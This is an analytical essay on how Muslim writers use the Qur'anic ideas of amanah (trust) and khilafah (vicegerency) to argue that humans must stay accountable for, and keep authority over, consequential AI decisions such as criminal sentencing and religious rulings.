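# Amanah and khilafah as grounds for human accountability in Islamic AI ethics

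## The Islamic concepts behind the argument

In Islamic ethics, *amanah* is a trust that someone must keep and answer for. *Khilafah* is the role of the *khalifah*, the Qur'an's word for the human being on earth, which readers take to mean either "deputy" or "successor". Many Muslim writers on artificial intelligence build an argument on these two ideas. God made human beings responsible for what they do on earth, they argue, so human beings must keep authority over the decisions that matter most, however capable machines become. Many of them also reason from the purposes of Islamic law, and that reasoning can favour an algorithm as well as rule one out. (The political caliphate takes its name from the same Arabic root as khilafah, but it plays no part here.)

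The argument concerns consequential decisions, meaning those that seriously affect someone's life, liberty, property, health or religious standing. Criminal sentencing is an example. Courts in several US states use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and a judge can consider its score when choosing a sentence. As long as the judge weighs the case, the program provides decision support. If the score fixed the sentence and no person judged the case, the court would have delegated the decision. A busy judge who follows the score every time falls between the two.

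Jurists, philosophers and engineers write about this subject, sometimes together. The jurists practise *fiqh*, the human effort to derive rulings from Islam's sources, and some sit in fiqh academies, councils that issue collective opinions on new questions. In *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation in North America, AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) want religious scholars and technologists to work out the law's objectives for the digital world together. Scholars of the Qur'an have their own approach. In the Malaysian study *Merekonstruksi Etika Kecerdasan Buatan melalui Nilai Ihsan dan Amanah dalam al-Quran*, Abu Bakar, Hussin and colleagues (2025) collected the verses on amanah and sorted them into themes ranging from human responsibility and government to ordinary commercial dealings. They describe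 research on AI and Islamic ethics as still at an early stage.

### The four texts

Writers on amanah and khilafah repeatedly cite three verses of the Qur'an and one *hadith*, a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did. None of the four mentions anything like a decision-making machine, so any application to algorithms is an inference by later readers. The verses below are from Mustafa Khattab's English translation, *The Clear Quran*.

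Qur'an 33:72 is the source of the idea that humanity as a whole holds a trust. In the verse, God says, "We offered the trust to the heavens and the earth and the mountains". They all declined it out of fear, and humanity took it on. The verse ends by describing human beings as wrongful and ignorant. Khattab adds in brackets that they wrong themselves and are ignorant of the consequences, which is his interpretation. Commentators disagree about what the trust was. Their answers range from the obligatory duties of religion to the "reason and volition" of Muhammad Asad's translation on al-quran.info. Ibn Kathir, a fourteenth-century commentator, lists several early opinions in his *Tafsir* and finds no contradiction between them, because each involves accepting commands and prohibitions, with a reward for those who fulfil them and punishment for those who do not. In one report he passes on,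 Adam asks what the trust involves before he accepts it, and God answers in the same terms.

A trust also requires its holder to have some freedom. Abdullah Yusuf Ali, another translator, observes in a note on al-quran.info that a trustee is expected to use the thing as directed but has the power to use it otherwise, and that without such power there is no trust. This fits the everyday meaning of the word, since people entrust money to the person who holds the key to a locked box rather than to the box itself.

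The word khalifah comes from Qur'an 2:30, where God tells the angels that he is about to place "a successive human authority on earth", in Khattab's translation. The angels ask why he would place there someone who will spread corruption and shed blood, when they already praise him, and God replies, "I know what you do not know." Translators disagree over khalifah. In the versions on quran.is, Yusuf Ali has "vicegerent", while Hilali and Khan have "generations after generations". The choice matters because a vicegerent holds an office on someone's behalf, while a generation merely follows the one before it. On either reading, the verse does not list tasks that humans must perform in person.

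The trusts in Qur'an 4:58 are more ordinary. God commands people "to return trusts to their rightful owners" and, when they judge between others, to "judge with fairness", as Khattab renders *An-Nisa 4:58*. His footnote, which appears in Tarteel's *Translation for 4:58*, connects the verse with the key of the Ka'ba. Mecca had just surrendered to the Muslims, and 'Ali, the Prophet's cousin and son-in-law, had taken the key by force from its non-Muslim keeper. According to the footnote, the Prophet received the verse inside the Ka'ba, along with an order to give the key back. So a trust in this sense can be an object or the office that goes with it, and it can be owed to someone of a different religion. This makes 4:58 easier than 33:72 to apply to an institution such as a court, which holds its power to sentence on behalf of other people. The verse requires fair judging, but its wording does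 not settle whether a court may hand part of that judging to a program.

The hadith *Sahih Muslim 1829a* appears in the book on government in a ninth-century collection. Ibn 'Umar, a companion of the Prophet, reported him as saying that each of his listeners was a shepherd and that "every one is answerable with regard to his flock". A ruler will answer for his subjects, a man for his family, a woman for her household and children, and a slave for his master's property. The slave answers for how he looked after property he does not own, which suggests that being in charge of something is enough to make a person answerable for it. These responsibilities also overlap, since a child in the woman's care is also a member of the man's family and a subject of the ruler. Nothing in the hadith suggests that one person's duty releases another from theirs.

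AbuTaleb and colleagues apply the hadith to the developers and executives behind AI systems, whose tools can shape the thinking of billions of people. This application is their own, but it stays fairly close to a text that begins with "every one of you". It is harder to say who is responsible for whom when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a court buys the result.

### Who answers, and to whom

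Jurists use the term *mukallaf* for a person whom a command can bind. Ramli (2025), in *Al-Taftāzānī's Discussion on the Nature of Man*, gives two conditions for this status, intellect and legal capacity. Mahmood, in *The Legally Accountable Person*, describes the threshold more practically as puberty and a sound mind, and divides legal capacity into two kinds. The capacity to have rights begins at birth, while the capacity to act with legal effect develops in stages, so a newborn can inherit a house but cannot sell it.

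Jurists find a basis for the threshold in another hadith, *Sunan Abi Dawud 4398*, in which the Prophet lists three people whose actions are not recorded: a sleeper until he wakes, someone who has lost his reason until he recovers it, and a boy until he reaches puberty. The collection places it in a chapter on theft by an insane person, so it concerns earthly courts as well as the final judgment.

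AbuTaleb and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot be mukallaf because it has no sentience, will or moral agency, and that a human being is therefore always responsible for what it does. The hadith of the three does not prove this by itself, since it concerns human beings who lack awareness or maturity, not programs. The exclusion rests on the conditions that Ramli describes, above all intellect, and so on a judgment about what AI systems are. AbuTaleb and colleagues recognize that someone might dispute this judgment, and when they discuss religious rulings they add an argument that avoids it. A scholar can state the reasoning behind a ruling and be held to it, they argue, whereas nobody answers for a model's output in that way. This second argument is stronger because it does not depend on settling what a mind is.

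A mukallaf is accountable both to God and to other people, but an act may make him answerable to only one of them. Muslims believe that God knows intentions as well as acts, whereas a judge has only the evidence. Classical jurists accordingly separated sin from *daman*, the legal liability to make good a loss. Someone who trips in a shop and breaks a vase owes the owner its price but has not sinned, while a vandal who smashes it on purpose has sinned and must also pay. Someone who neglects an obligatory prayer has sinned but owes nobody compensation. A mufti, a scholar qualified to answer questions of Islamic law, can tell a questioner in a *fatwa* where he stands before God, but only a judge can compel him to pay.

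AbuTaleb and colleagues illustrate the gap with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an American statute that shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. In their view, a company that no one can sue may still have done wrong and must still answer for the harm. By the same reasoning, a sentencing judge who follows a faulty score may break no rule of procedure and yet have to answer to God for the prisoner.

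A secular ethicist could accept nearly all of this, since the distinction between immunity and innocence is not unique to Islam. Belief in a final reckoning adds a reason for restraint in cases no court will ever examine. AbuTaleb and colleagues rely on this belief to curb profitable exploitation that escapes the law, but it can restrain only the people who hold it.

### Purposes, benefits and harms

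Amanah and the shepherd hadith identify who is accountable, but they offer less guidance on which uses of an algorithm are acceptable. For that, writers turn to *maqasid al-shari'a*, the purposes of Islamic law. Classical jurists, including al-Ghazali (died 1111), held that the law protects religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. They derived this list by looking for what the law's individual rulings had in common. The ban on theft, for instance, protects property, and the ban on wine protects the intellect. Later scholars have proposed adding honour, justice or freedom.

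Jurists also sort whatever serves these purposes into three tiers: essentials, without which one of the five would be lost; needs, without which people manage, but with hardship; and enhancements, which make life easier or more pleasant. In a household's water supply, enough clean water to keep the family alive is an essential, a kitchen tap that replaces a long daily walk to a well is a need, and a filter that improves the taste is an enhancement. When the tiers conflict, the more basic one takes priority, so a town in a drought should fill drinking bottles before it runs its fountains. The sorting also depends on circumstances. For someone who lives alone and is too ill to walk to the well, the tap is an essential.

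This sorting matters a great deal for algorithms. In a hospital with plenty of specialists, a program that reads medical scans may mainly add speed, which a jurist could class as an enhancement that does not justify any real risk to patients. In a hospital with no specialist, the same program might be the only way to catch a fatal disease in time. Two jurists could therefore agree on every principle and still reach opposite conclusions about the program because they have different hospitals in mind.

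The weighing uses the terms *maslaha* (benefit) and *mafsada* (harm). Unlike an economist's costs and benefits, both include effects on the next life. AbuTaleb and colleagues take as their classical model the Qur'an's judgment that wine and gambling have some benefit for people but that "their sin is greater than their benefit". On this model, an assessment of an AI tutor would cover its effects on a pupil's faith and character as well as on exam results. This wider scope makes disagreements harder to resolve, because no trial can measure an effect on the hereafter and the assessor has to rely on religious judgment.

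AbuTaleb and colleagues hold that no amount of benefit can justify an act that Islamic law clearly prohibits. They would weigh benefits against harms only in the many cases where the texts give no direct answer, and in some of these every option does harm. Their example is facial recognition, which can help the police find missing children but which China has used in persecuting the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority. They argue that a government that must either ban the technology or risk its abuse should look for the option that does the least harm overall.

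Two further rules favour caution in this weighing. *Sadd al-dhara'i'*, literally "blocking the means", forbids an otherwise permitted act that is likely to lead to harm. In a common textbook example, selling grapes is lawful, but jurists who apply the rule forbid selling them to a buyer who will make wine from them. AbuTaleb and colleagues apply the rule to religious content written by AI, reasoning that even if today's systems cannot really issue rulings, people may grow used to taking spiritual guidance from machines.

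The grape seller knows what the buyer intends, whereas the effect on religious habits is a prediction about a whole society. AbuTaleb and colleagues accept that the rule can apply to harms that are neither immediate nor certain. If it covered every possible harm, it would block almost every useful technology, so the argument needs some evidence that the feared habit is forming.

The other rule is the maxim that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefit. AbuTaleb and colleagues give the example of a system that could improve children's schooling but might expose them to harmful content. Protecting the children comes first, even at the expense of their education. The maxim is more workable if it gives priority to preventing harm only when the harm is graver than the benefit or the two are close. If any harm outweighed any benefit, surgery would be unlawful. The verse on wine and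 gambling also suggests that harm and benefit must be weighed, because it compares the size of the sin with the size of the benefit, and there would be no reason to compare them if the mere presence of harm decided the matter. Read this way, the maxim matters most in doubtful cases and adds little when one side clearly outweighs the other. It is also open to the objection that withholding a useful system can itself be a harm.

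Most of this reasoning takes place within fiqh, but Islamic ethics is broader. *Islamic Law and Ethics*, an anthology from the International Institute of Islamic Thought, examines Islamic law in relation to ethics in general. As Ramli explains, al-Ghazali compared the jurist's work to a harvest, in which the sources are the tree and the rulings are the fruit, and the rulings class acts as mandatory, preferred, permitted, disliked or forbidden. A person can do only what is permitted and still act badly, so AbuTaleb and colleagues ask developers for *adab*, the character and manners proper to their work, and *ihsan*, doing good beyond what justice strictly requires. They cite Qur'an 16:90, in which God commands justice and ihsan together. A judge who used a lawful risk score as the rules allow would meet the demands of justice, while ihsan might mean also reading the rest of the defendant's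 file.

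## Why amanah is said to keep responsibility with humans

Muslim writers on AI often move from amanah to human control within a sentence or two. Laid out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. God offered a trust, and human beings accepted it.
2. Because they hold this trust, God judges them on what they intend and choose.
3. A machine intends nothing, and God will not judge it.
4. A machine therefore cannot take over a human being's responsibility.
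5. Human beings must therefore keep authority over consequential decisions.

The argument starts from Qur'an 33:72. Writers usually base its emphasis on intention on the hadith "Actions are only by intentions". Rehman and Khalid (2026), in *Conscience after Code*, infer from the hadith that two acts can look alike and differ in moral worth. For example, two loan officers may send the same rejection letter, one out of spite and the other out of honest doubt.

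AbuTaleb and colleagues support the claim that responsibility cannot pass to a machine by citing the verse "Every soul is held in pledge for what it has earned", which seems to rule out a transfer even between two people. A minister who gives a case to a deputy still answers for choosing and supervising the deputy, while the deputy answers for the decision. If the minister gives the case to a program instead, nobody in the ministry can take the deputy's share of the responsibility, so it falls on the minister or on the people who built and sold the program. The minister is responsible in both cases, but the machine's lack of intention changes how many people share that responsibility.

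The last step, to human authority over decisions, does not follow from the other four. They establish only that some human being will answer for what an algorithm does. That would be true even if a court let a program decide every sentence, because the officials who installed it would answer for the results. The argument needs a further premise, such as that a person can properly answer for a decision only by making it, and someone could accept everything in 33:72 but reject that premise.

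### What humanity accepted in Qur'an 33:72

How much the verse can support depends on which of the commentators' interpretations of the trust is right. Besides religious duty and reason, al-Tabari (died 923) reports the view that the trust is the property people leave in each other's keeping. One report in his commentary applies the verse more narrowly, to a story in which Adam asks the heavens, the earth and the mountains to look after his household while he travels. They refuse, his son Cain agrees, and Cain then murders his brother. Al-Tabari himself preferred a broad reading that covers every trust, whether religious or between people, reasoning that God did not single one out.

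If the trust is religious duty, a machine cannot hold it, just as it cannot owe a prayer, because God has not addressed the command to it. If the trust is reason and free will, whether a machine is excluded depends on whether it has those capacities, and anyone who came to believe that an AI system reasons and chooses would have to reconsider. If the trust is property left for safekeeping, the verse is mainly about returning things to their owners, which gives little reason to think that the keeper must do all the guarding in person.

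This disagreement weakens the argument only a little, because its first two steps need only the element that Ibn Kathir found in all the opinions, namely commands that carry reward or punishment. It is a bigger problem for writers who want specific guidance from the verse. *Al-Ghazali's Principle of Trust (Amanah) as a Framework for Ethical AI Governance in Organizations* (Serevan, 2025) cites 33:72 for the idea that betraying a trust amounts to being unfaithful to God, but that idea is not in the verse. Qur'an 8:27 comes closer, since there God tells believers not to betray him and the Messenger, or knowingly betray their own trusts.

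Readers also disagree about the verb "carried". Most take it to mean that humanity accepted the trust. But in Arabic, to carry a trust can also mean to keep it when one should return it, and the grammarian al-Zajjaj, a contemporary of al-Tabari, understood the verse that way. On his reading, the heavens, the earth and the mountains refused to betray the trust, and the human being betrayed it. The argument can still work on this reading, since only someone who holds a trust can betray it, but it can no longer rely on the idea that humanity volunteered.

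That picture is hard to reconcile with the end of the verse, where God calls the human being unjust and ignorant. A supporter of algorithmic sentencing could quote those words to question why humans should be left in charge of other people's liberty.

Rehman and Khalid quote the whole verse, including its ending, and go straight on to conclude that human beings hold power as "entrusted bearers". Elsewhere they address a closely related objection, that conscience would be a poor foundation for AI ethics because people deceive themselves and mistake desire for sincerity. They answer that classical Muslim moralists began from this weakness. By conscience they mean something that a person trains through worship, revelation and regular self-examination, not whatever a person feels sure about.

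The next verse, 33:73, offers a simpler answer. In it, God punishes hypocrites and idolaters and turns in mercy to believers. The harsh description of humans at the end of 33:72 therefore leads into a judgment, and people can deserve judgment without being good at what they do. A driver who never checks the mirrors is answerable for a crash because of that carelessness. So the description is compatible with humans answering for what machines do in their name, but it counts against defending human authority on the ground that people decide better. It may even be a reason to give an unjust or ignorant judge a tool that catches mistakes, provided that someone answers for the tool.

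### Accountable authorship

AbuTaleb and colleagues offer the jurists' version of the argument, which mainly concerns *ijtihad*, the reasoning by which a qualified scholar reaches a ruling that the texts do not spell out. They hold that *ijtihad* requires "accountable authorship", meaning that the author forms an intention, can explain the reasoning behind the ruling and be held to it, and is personally liable for the ruling before God and the community. A language model reaches its answer by an opaque statistical process, and in their view that answer has no such author.

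They apply the same idea to other religious writing. An imam who delivers a ChatGPT-drafted sermon as his own scholarship weakens the connection between intention, effort and ownership, and listeners lose track of who is responsible for what they hear. They also say that anyone who uses a machine's output has to verify it, and that the audience has no duty to presume it is true. The rule is practical because every AI-written claim has a responsible person as soon as somebody relies on it.

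Some elements of authorship are less secure than others. Intention brings back the question of what a mind is, which AbuTaleb and colleagues hoped to avoid, because denying that a model forms intentions is a claim about what goes on inside it. The ability to give reasons also separates humans from models less clearly than it seems to. A model will write a justification when asked. The justification may not describe the process that produced the answer, but people also explain their decisions with reasons that did not move them at the time. AbuTaleb and colleagues themselves value a mufti's spiritual insight into a questioner's unstated needs, and it is hard to see how a mufti could set out that insight as a chain of reasoning.

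Personal liability is the strongest part of the argument. A scholar who issues a reckless ruling can lose the community's trust and, Muslims believe, will answer to God for it. A model that produces the same ruling loses nothing, and although its developer may withdraw it, doing so does not hold the model responsible.

Accountable authorship gives a usable test when applied to a court. A judge who set a sentence by a COMPAS score alone could report the number but not explain how this defendant's history led to it. A judge who read the file, formed a view and treated the score as one consideration could give reasons for the sentence and defend them. Here the juristic version comes closest to supplying the missing premise, that some decisions call for reasons and only a person who has thought about the case can give them.

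Accountable authorship was developed for religious rulings, and it does not cover every consequential decision. Doctors start treatment based on a blood analyser's reading, and no one expects them to work through the chemistry by hand first. If a patient asks why, it is enough to say that the laboratory has tested the machine and found it accurate. Most people would probably want more than evidence that a risk score predicts well on average before a judge sent them to prison, which suggests that sentencing calls for reasons about the individual in a way that a blood test does not. Extending accountable authorship to courts, banks and hospitals would require an account of which decisions are like rulings and which are like blood tests.

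### The objection that scholars are programmed too

Some critics reply that human scholars are also "programmed" by their teachers and culture. A student who spends ten years with teachers of one legal school will tend to reason as they do, and may be no better than a model at tracing where a conviction came from.

AbuTaleb and colleagues respond first by rejecting the materialism they see behind the strongest form of the objection. They hold that a scholar has moral agency, spiritual insight and accountability before God, and cannot be reduced to the sum of past influences. This argument will persuade only readers who already agree. AbuTaleb and colleagues then grant, for the sake of argument, that the scholar's training resembles the model's, but say the two still differ in the ways that matter for a ruling, because the scholar can explain it and is liable for it.

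The developers of an Islamic AI assistant distinguish scholars from AI models in a different way. In *Ansari* (2026), a paper named after the assistant, they describe how the underlying model was formed, first by training on a huge quantity of text and then by further training guided by written principles. They think this process encodes broadly Western values, whereas a religious community has "debugged moral formation over centuries through communal practice". In their view, the instructions that developers add to a finished model only partly fill the gap. This concedes a good deal to the critics, because it accepts that scholar and model both have a formation and claims only that the scholar's is better tested.

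That difference could shrink. A seminary could train a model on texts of its own choosing and have scholars correct it for decades. The model might then reason very much like a graduate of the seminary, but it still could not be ashamed of a bad ruling or lose its good name over one. The second reply from AbuTaleb and colleagues holds even in this case, because good teaching does not make a model someone who can be called to account.

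The reply also permits more than AbuTaleb and colleagues want. Suppose a scholar asks a model for a draft ruling, checks every source, satisfies himself that the reasoning is sound and issues the ruling under his own name. He has an intention, can defend the reasoning and is liable for the result. AbuTaleb and colleagues would still not allow this, because they want all the analysis and conclusions to come from human scholars, with AI confined to research. Accountable authorship alone does not justify that restriction. They need another reason, such as evidence that scholars who start from a fluent draft stop checking it properly. They report studies in which fluent AI text made people less inclined to check facts, and that evidence supports their stricter rule better than the definition of authorship does.

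### Conscience and character

Other writers treat amanah as a character trait. Serevan takes the idea from al-Ghazali, a moralist and mystic as well as a jurist, and mainly from his *Ihya' 'Ulum al-Din* (*The Revival of the Religious Sciences*). In this reading, a person with amanah meets obligations without needing supervision. Serevan connects it with sincerity, justice and *muhasabah*, the habit of calling oneself to account.

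Serevan then compares these values with the European Union's AI Act, the OECD's AI principles and the engineering body IEEE's guidance on ethical design. They have much in common, including fairness and accountability. But Serevan thinks the modern frameworks lack a motive, because they set out values without giving people an inner reason to follow them. In the resulting model, leaders who have amanah set policies and oversight for their organisation's AI, which leads employees and the public to trust the systems. The practical measures include audit trails and explainable AI.

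Some scholars doubt that anyone can trust a machine, because it has no free will. Serevan answers that trust in AI can rest on the intentions and ethics of the people who design and deploy it. This agrees with the claim that responsibility stays with humans, and it explains why a bank's customers might care about the character of its directors as well as the accuracy of its software.

The model offers little guidance on which decisions humans must keep. An honest director could automate every loan decision, keep perfect records and take full responsibility for the outcome without violating any part of it. The model also assumes that leaders of this kind deploy AI more carefully than leaders who merely fear a fine, but this is untested, and Serevan acknowledges that the study has no empirical evidence. Sincerity is also hard to observe from outside, which may be why the practical measures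 look so much like ordinary compliance.

Rehman and Khalid also start from character, but they reach a more definite view of human authority. Their account centres on *taqwa*, an awareness of God that restrains a person whether or not anyone is watching. They explain it through fasting. Someone who is fasting could easily eat in secret and deny it, but refrains because God would know. They argue that regulation can deter abuse and make conduct traceable, but cannot produce that kind of restraint. They accept that human weakness makes outward rules necessary, and object only to treating compliance as the whole of ethics.

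Rehman and Khalid therefore distinguish assistance from substitution. A translation program assists a reader who still takes responsibility for understanding the text. A decision-support system can organise the relevant information, but in their phrase it should not become "the silent sovereign of human judgement". Keeping a human involved is not enough to prevent this. An official who has to approve two hundred recommendations in a morning is involved, but has no time to disagree with any of them. Rehman and Khalid would count the official's oversight as real only if he kept his own judgement and was free to refuse a recommendation that was efficient but wrong. In high-impact fields, they would allow AI only where people can review and contest its decisions and a human remains accountable for them.

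Their argument suggests another way to fill the gap before the last step. People who stop making judgments may lose the ability to make them, and an official who can no longer tell a bad recommendation from a good one cannot carry out the trust, even if he remains answerable for it. This reasoning depends on whether delegation weakens the capacity a trustee needs, not on whether someone can answer for a decision that another party made.

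This worry is plausible, but it depends on facts about habit and skill. Rehman and Khalid cite other literature for these facts and give no measurements of their own. The worry also doesn't support a rule that applies to every case. A court could let a program handle some routine matters and keep its judges in practice with others, much as airline pilots can use an autopilot and still practise landing by hand. If the worry is loss of skill, regular practice might be the remedy, and the amount needed would vary by profession.

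### Taha Abderrahmane's trusteeship paradigm

The most ambitious version comes from the Moroccan philosopher Taha Abderrahmane. *The Question of Ethics* (Hashas, 2014) outlines his thought, which in its later phase centres on what he calls the trusteeship paradigm (*i'timaniyya*, from the same Arabic root as amanah). In his view, human beings willingly accepted a responsibility from God to do good on earth. That acceptance binds the whole person, in relation to self, other people, nature and the rest of creation, so he rejects any attempt to separate ethics from religion, politics or knowledge.

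Abderrahmane also rejects the Greek definition of the human being as the rational animal. He holds that ethics, not reason, makes someone human. Hashas explains that Abderrahmane distinguishes an "abstract" reason that describes things, a "guided" reason that directs action and a "supported" reason through which one comes to know a thing's inner identity. He thinks Greek and Western philosophy reached only the first two. In his view, the philosopher's task is to ask the "responsible question", which the questioner must also answer in practice. The Arabic words for "question" and "responsibility" share a root, which supports his link between the two. In the shepherd hadith, the person who is "answerable" for a flock is literally someone who will be asked about it.

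Hashas was not writing about AI, but the reversal has implications for it. On Abderrahmane's view, a system could surpass every jurist at legal reasoning and still not hold the trust, because it would have accepted nothing from God. If reason were the essence of a human being, each advance in machine reasoning would bring machines closer to holding the trust. Abderrahmane's view therefore protects the third step of the argument from new technical results better than the claim that machines merely predict words.

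Abderrahmane argues that there is no human being without ethics and no ethics without religion, so there can be no human being without religion. An atheist who keeps her promises looks like a counterexample to the second premise, unless he defines "religion" broadly enough to include her. His admirers call the project a philosophical earthquake, according to Hashas, and his critics call it a regression. Someone who rejects his equation of ethics with religion can still accept that being able to reason is different from being responsible.

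In *Islamic Ethics and AI* (2025), Ali, Bouzoubaa, Gelli and colleagues apply trusteeship to AI through three covenants, which they call ontological, epistemological and existential. *Muslims and the Machine* (2026), an essay in Amaliah, an online magazine for Muslim women, explains them as responsibilities towards God, knowledge and creation. The essay addresses people who use AI, but much of its reasoning also applies to those who build it.

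Under the ontological covenant, a human being is by nature a creature already obligated to God. *Unlocking the Covenant in the Quran* (2025), a thesis from Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, presents the covenant as the foundation of moral agency in Abderrahmane's thought and the human being as a "witness, trustee, and transmitter" of divine meaning. The word "witness" recalls Qur'an 7:172, where Adam's descendants testify that God is their Lord. Under this covenant, a client's specification would never be a complete defence for a developer. Before building a program that scores people, the developer would have to be ready to answer for its purpose. Amaliah's essay comes closest to this when it discusses Lavender, a system that, according to Human Rights Watch, the Israeli military has used to score residents of Gaza numerically on how likely they are to be marked as targets. The writer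 concludes, "Accountability before Allah cannot be outsourced to an algorithm." On that view, the engineer who wrote the scoring code remains answerable along with the officer who acts on the score.

The epistemological covenant makes knowledge a trust. The essay contrasts a model with the *isnad*, the chain of named transmitters by which Muslim scholars judge whether a hadith is reliable. A chatbot can invent a saying of the Prophet and attach a false source to it. Under the covenant, users must check such claims before repeating them. Developers would have to track where their training data came from and test whether the model makes up quotations. The writer also treats personal data as amanah and objects to image generators trained on artists' work without permission. So a developer would not be justified in using someone's photographs just because they were easy to collect.

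The existential covenant extends responsibility to the rest of creation. The essay cites researchers' estimate that data-centre cooling alone took about 700,000 litres of fresh water when OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. It pairs this with a hadith in which the Prophet disapproves of wasting water while washing for prayer, even beside a flowing river. A developer could respond by measuring a system's use of water and energy, choosing a smaller model where one would do, and asking whether the product is worth building.

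These covenants greatly widen what a developer has to answer for, but they do much less to settle who should make a particular decision. A company could document its data, save water and sincerely try to serve God, and still sell a court a program that sentences people without a judge. To rule that out, a trusteeship theorist would have to argue that passing sentence is part of the trust that humanity accepted. Abderrahmane's insistence that the trust binds the whole person might support that claim, but he would need further argument to derive a list of decisions that no one may delegate.

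Ali and colleagues also object that most Islamic writing on AI applies the purposes of Islamic law and its legal maxims, which they say jurists first developed for problems of law, not ethics. They consider a philosophy of ethics better suited to AI and say that the harms of data-driven AI in a neoliberal economy call for an overhaul of worldview. Belabes (2026), in *AI systems at the test of Revelation*, also sets aside justifications of AI based on fiqh and maqasid. He starts from Qur'an 2:29, where God creates everything on earth "for you", and argues that these words give creation a purpose without making human beings its owners. A person is therefore an *amin*, a trustworthy keeper, who must respect the rights of God and of other creatures. Belabes wants people to ask what a technology is for and what it does to them, and does not aim to catalogue permitted and forbidden systems.

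The complaint is partly right. A ruling that a risk score is permitted does not tell a programmer how to behave when a manager wants to release it before testing is finished. But the complaint overstates the divide between law and ethics. Rehman and Khalid, who care about conscience above all, make the purposes of the law one of the foundations of their framework because they think piety alone gives no criteria for evaluating a system. AbuTaleb and colleagues join rulings to character. The legal tradition also has a way to rank competing goods, which the covenants appear to lack. Suppose a developer could make a medical chatbot more truthful by training a much larger model, but doing so would use far more water in a dry region. The duty to knowledge favours the larger model, and the duty to creation favours the smaller one. Two sincere trustees could disagree about which to build, and a regulator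 choosing between them would soon be asking which need was more basic and how much harm each option would do.

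## Khilafah and the dispute over whether humans are God's deputies

Amanah makes humans answerable for what they do, but it does not settle how much authority they have over the rest of creation. On that question, many Muslim writers look to Qur'an 2:30, where God announces that he will place a khalifah on earth. If khalifah means God's deputy, humans hold an office whose powers they did not create and cannot use as they like.

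In the khilafah argument about AI, humans are like the governor of a king's province. The governor settles disputes and collects taxes in the king's name, but the province belongs to the king. He must follow the king's instructions, and he cannot sell the land or hand his seal to someone the king never appointed. According to the argument, God likewise gave humans limited authority over creation, and they must use it on his terms. A machine is one of the things in their charge, because they made it from materials that already belonged to God. If they let it rule over people, they give their authority to something they were appointed to govern.

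This argument does not depend on how well the machine performs or on what people want. A program could judge more accurately than any human court and still have no appointment. If everyone in a town voted to let a program run the courts, a defender of the argument could reply that the authority was not theirs to give.

Deputyship also implies a view of what a human being is. Umar (2011), in *Image of God*, contrasts man as God's vicegerent with man as "a cunning animal with no destiny beyond the grave". He quotes the Iranian philosopher Seyyed Hossein Nasr, who describes traditional man as a bridge between heaven and earth, and modern man as a rebel who has tried to take over God's role. The passage is about modern humanity in general, but a critic of AI companies could easily use it.

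### Restraint and refusal

Under this argument, people must use their power with restraint and must not give it up. They can meet one of these duties without the other. Suppose a welfare office lets a small, energy-efficient program decide every claim with no human involved. The office is restrained in its use of resources, but it has given up its authority. If a caseworker at another office decides every claim with the help of a huge model whose data centre drains a dry region's water, she has kept her authority, but the office has used its power badly.

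AbuTaleb and colleagues use khilafah to argue for restraint. They want engineers and executives to see their work as stewardship, because technical decisions have spiritual and social consequences. An engineer who sets the threshold at which a fraud detector freezes bank accounts, for example, also affects how many innocent customers cannot pay their rent.

They use the word again in discussing the environment. They report that an ordinary text prompt now uses about 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, as much as watching television for less than nine seconds. But total demand remains a serious problem because people send so many prompts and training the largest models takes so much power. They conclude that Muslims should sometimes abstain from AI when its ecological harm outweighs its benefit to the community. They also want Muslim professionals to press for smaller models and for openness about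 the computing power and data that companies use.

Neither passage forbids handing a decision to a machine. AbuTaleb and colleagues do forbid it for fatwas, but they base this on accountable authorship and on weighing harms against benefits. They treat khilafah mainly as a duty of care. The claim that a deputy may not surrender his post needs a separate defence, and it applies to humans only if they are God's deputies.

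### How "successor" became "deputy"

The Arabic root of khalifah refers to coming after someone or taking their place. In Qur'an 2:30, God does not say whose place the khalifah will take. Shavarani (2024), in *The Position of Humanity in Islamic Environmental Theology*, points out that the word khalifah appears twice in the text but the phrase "khalifah of God" never does. Commentators therefore had to work out whom the khalifah followed or represented.

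Several of them answered with a story that Tlili (2012) retells in *Animals in the Qur’an*. Jinn, the spirits of Islamic belief, once lived on earth, where they spread corruption and shed blood. God sent an army of angels, who killed many of the jinn and chased the survivors to distant parts. He then created Adam to replace them. The story would explain how the angels in 2:30 could predict that the newcomer would be violent, since they had already seen the jinn's violence.

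Tlili builds on research by the historian Wadad al-Qadi, who examined the earliest commentaries and found five meanings for khalifah and related words. Three involved succession or replacement, and these dominated. The other two were inhabiting and cultivating the earth, and governing. Al-Qadi found only one early commentator, Sufyan al-Thawri (died 778), who truly took the word to mean governing, and she considered him late for the period. She found nothing in the Arabic root to support either "cultivate" or "rule", and suggested that both meanings arose as Muslim society became more urban and complex. Few writings survive from those years, so her findings are better evidence of which readings were common than of what every early Muslim believed.

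By the time later commentators wrote, khalifah was also the ruler's title. Liew's *Sunni Tafsīr Commentaries on the Qurʾanic Term Khalīfah* traces how political language entered commentary on Qur'an 2:30. Al-Tabari explained that the supreme ruler is a khalifah because he replaces the ruler before him. From the twelfth century, commentators such as al-Razi and al-Qurtubi described Adam as God's deputy in carrying out God's rulings, commands and punishments. These duties closely resembled those that scholars assigned to the caliph. Al-Qurtubi treated the verse as the basis for appointing a ruler whom Muslims must obey. Liew thinks the commentators shared a vocabulary with people who wrote about the caliphate, but does not think they were trying to support the caliphate. Some commentators resisted this vocabulary, most explicitly the Andalusian Ibn 'Atiyya (died 1147).

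Many who accepted "deputy" did not apply it to everyone. Al-Baydawi (died 1286) reserved it for prophets, who mediate between God and ordinary people. Ismaili Gnosis' *Imamat as the Eternal Sunnah of Allah (Part 1)* cites al-Naysaburi, an author from the Ismaili branch of Shi'i Islam, who used 2:30 to argue that the earth always has a khalifah of God, the living Imam. These restrictions matter for AI because, if God's deputy is a prophet, a caliph or an Imam, neither a software engineer nor an ordinary judge holds that office under 2:30.

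According to the historian Fritz Steppat, whose work Tlili also reports, al-Ghazali did not limit deputyship to prophets and was far ahead of most orthodox scholars of his time. The mystic Ibn 'Arabi (died 1240) gave humanity a similarly high rank, though one that has more to do with knowing God than with managing anything on his behalf. Murad (2015) explains in *Vicegerency and Nature* that Ibn 'Arabi taught that God created the world in order to be known, and that only human beings can know him fully, because the human soul can reflect all that he is.

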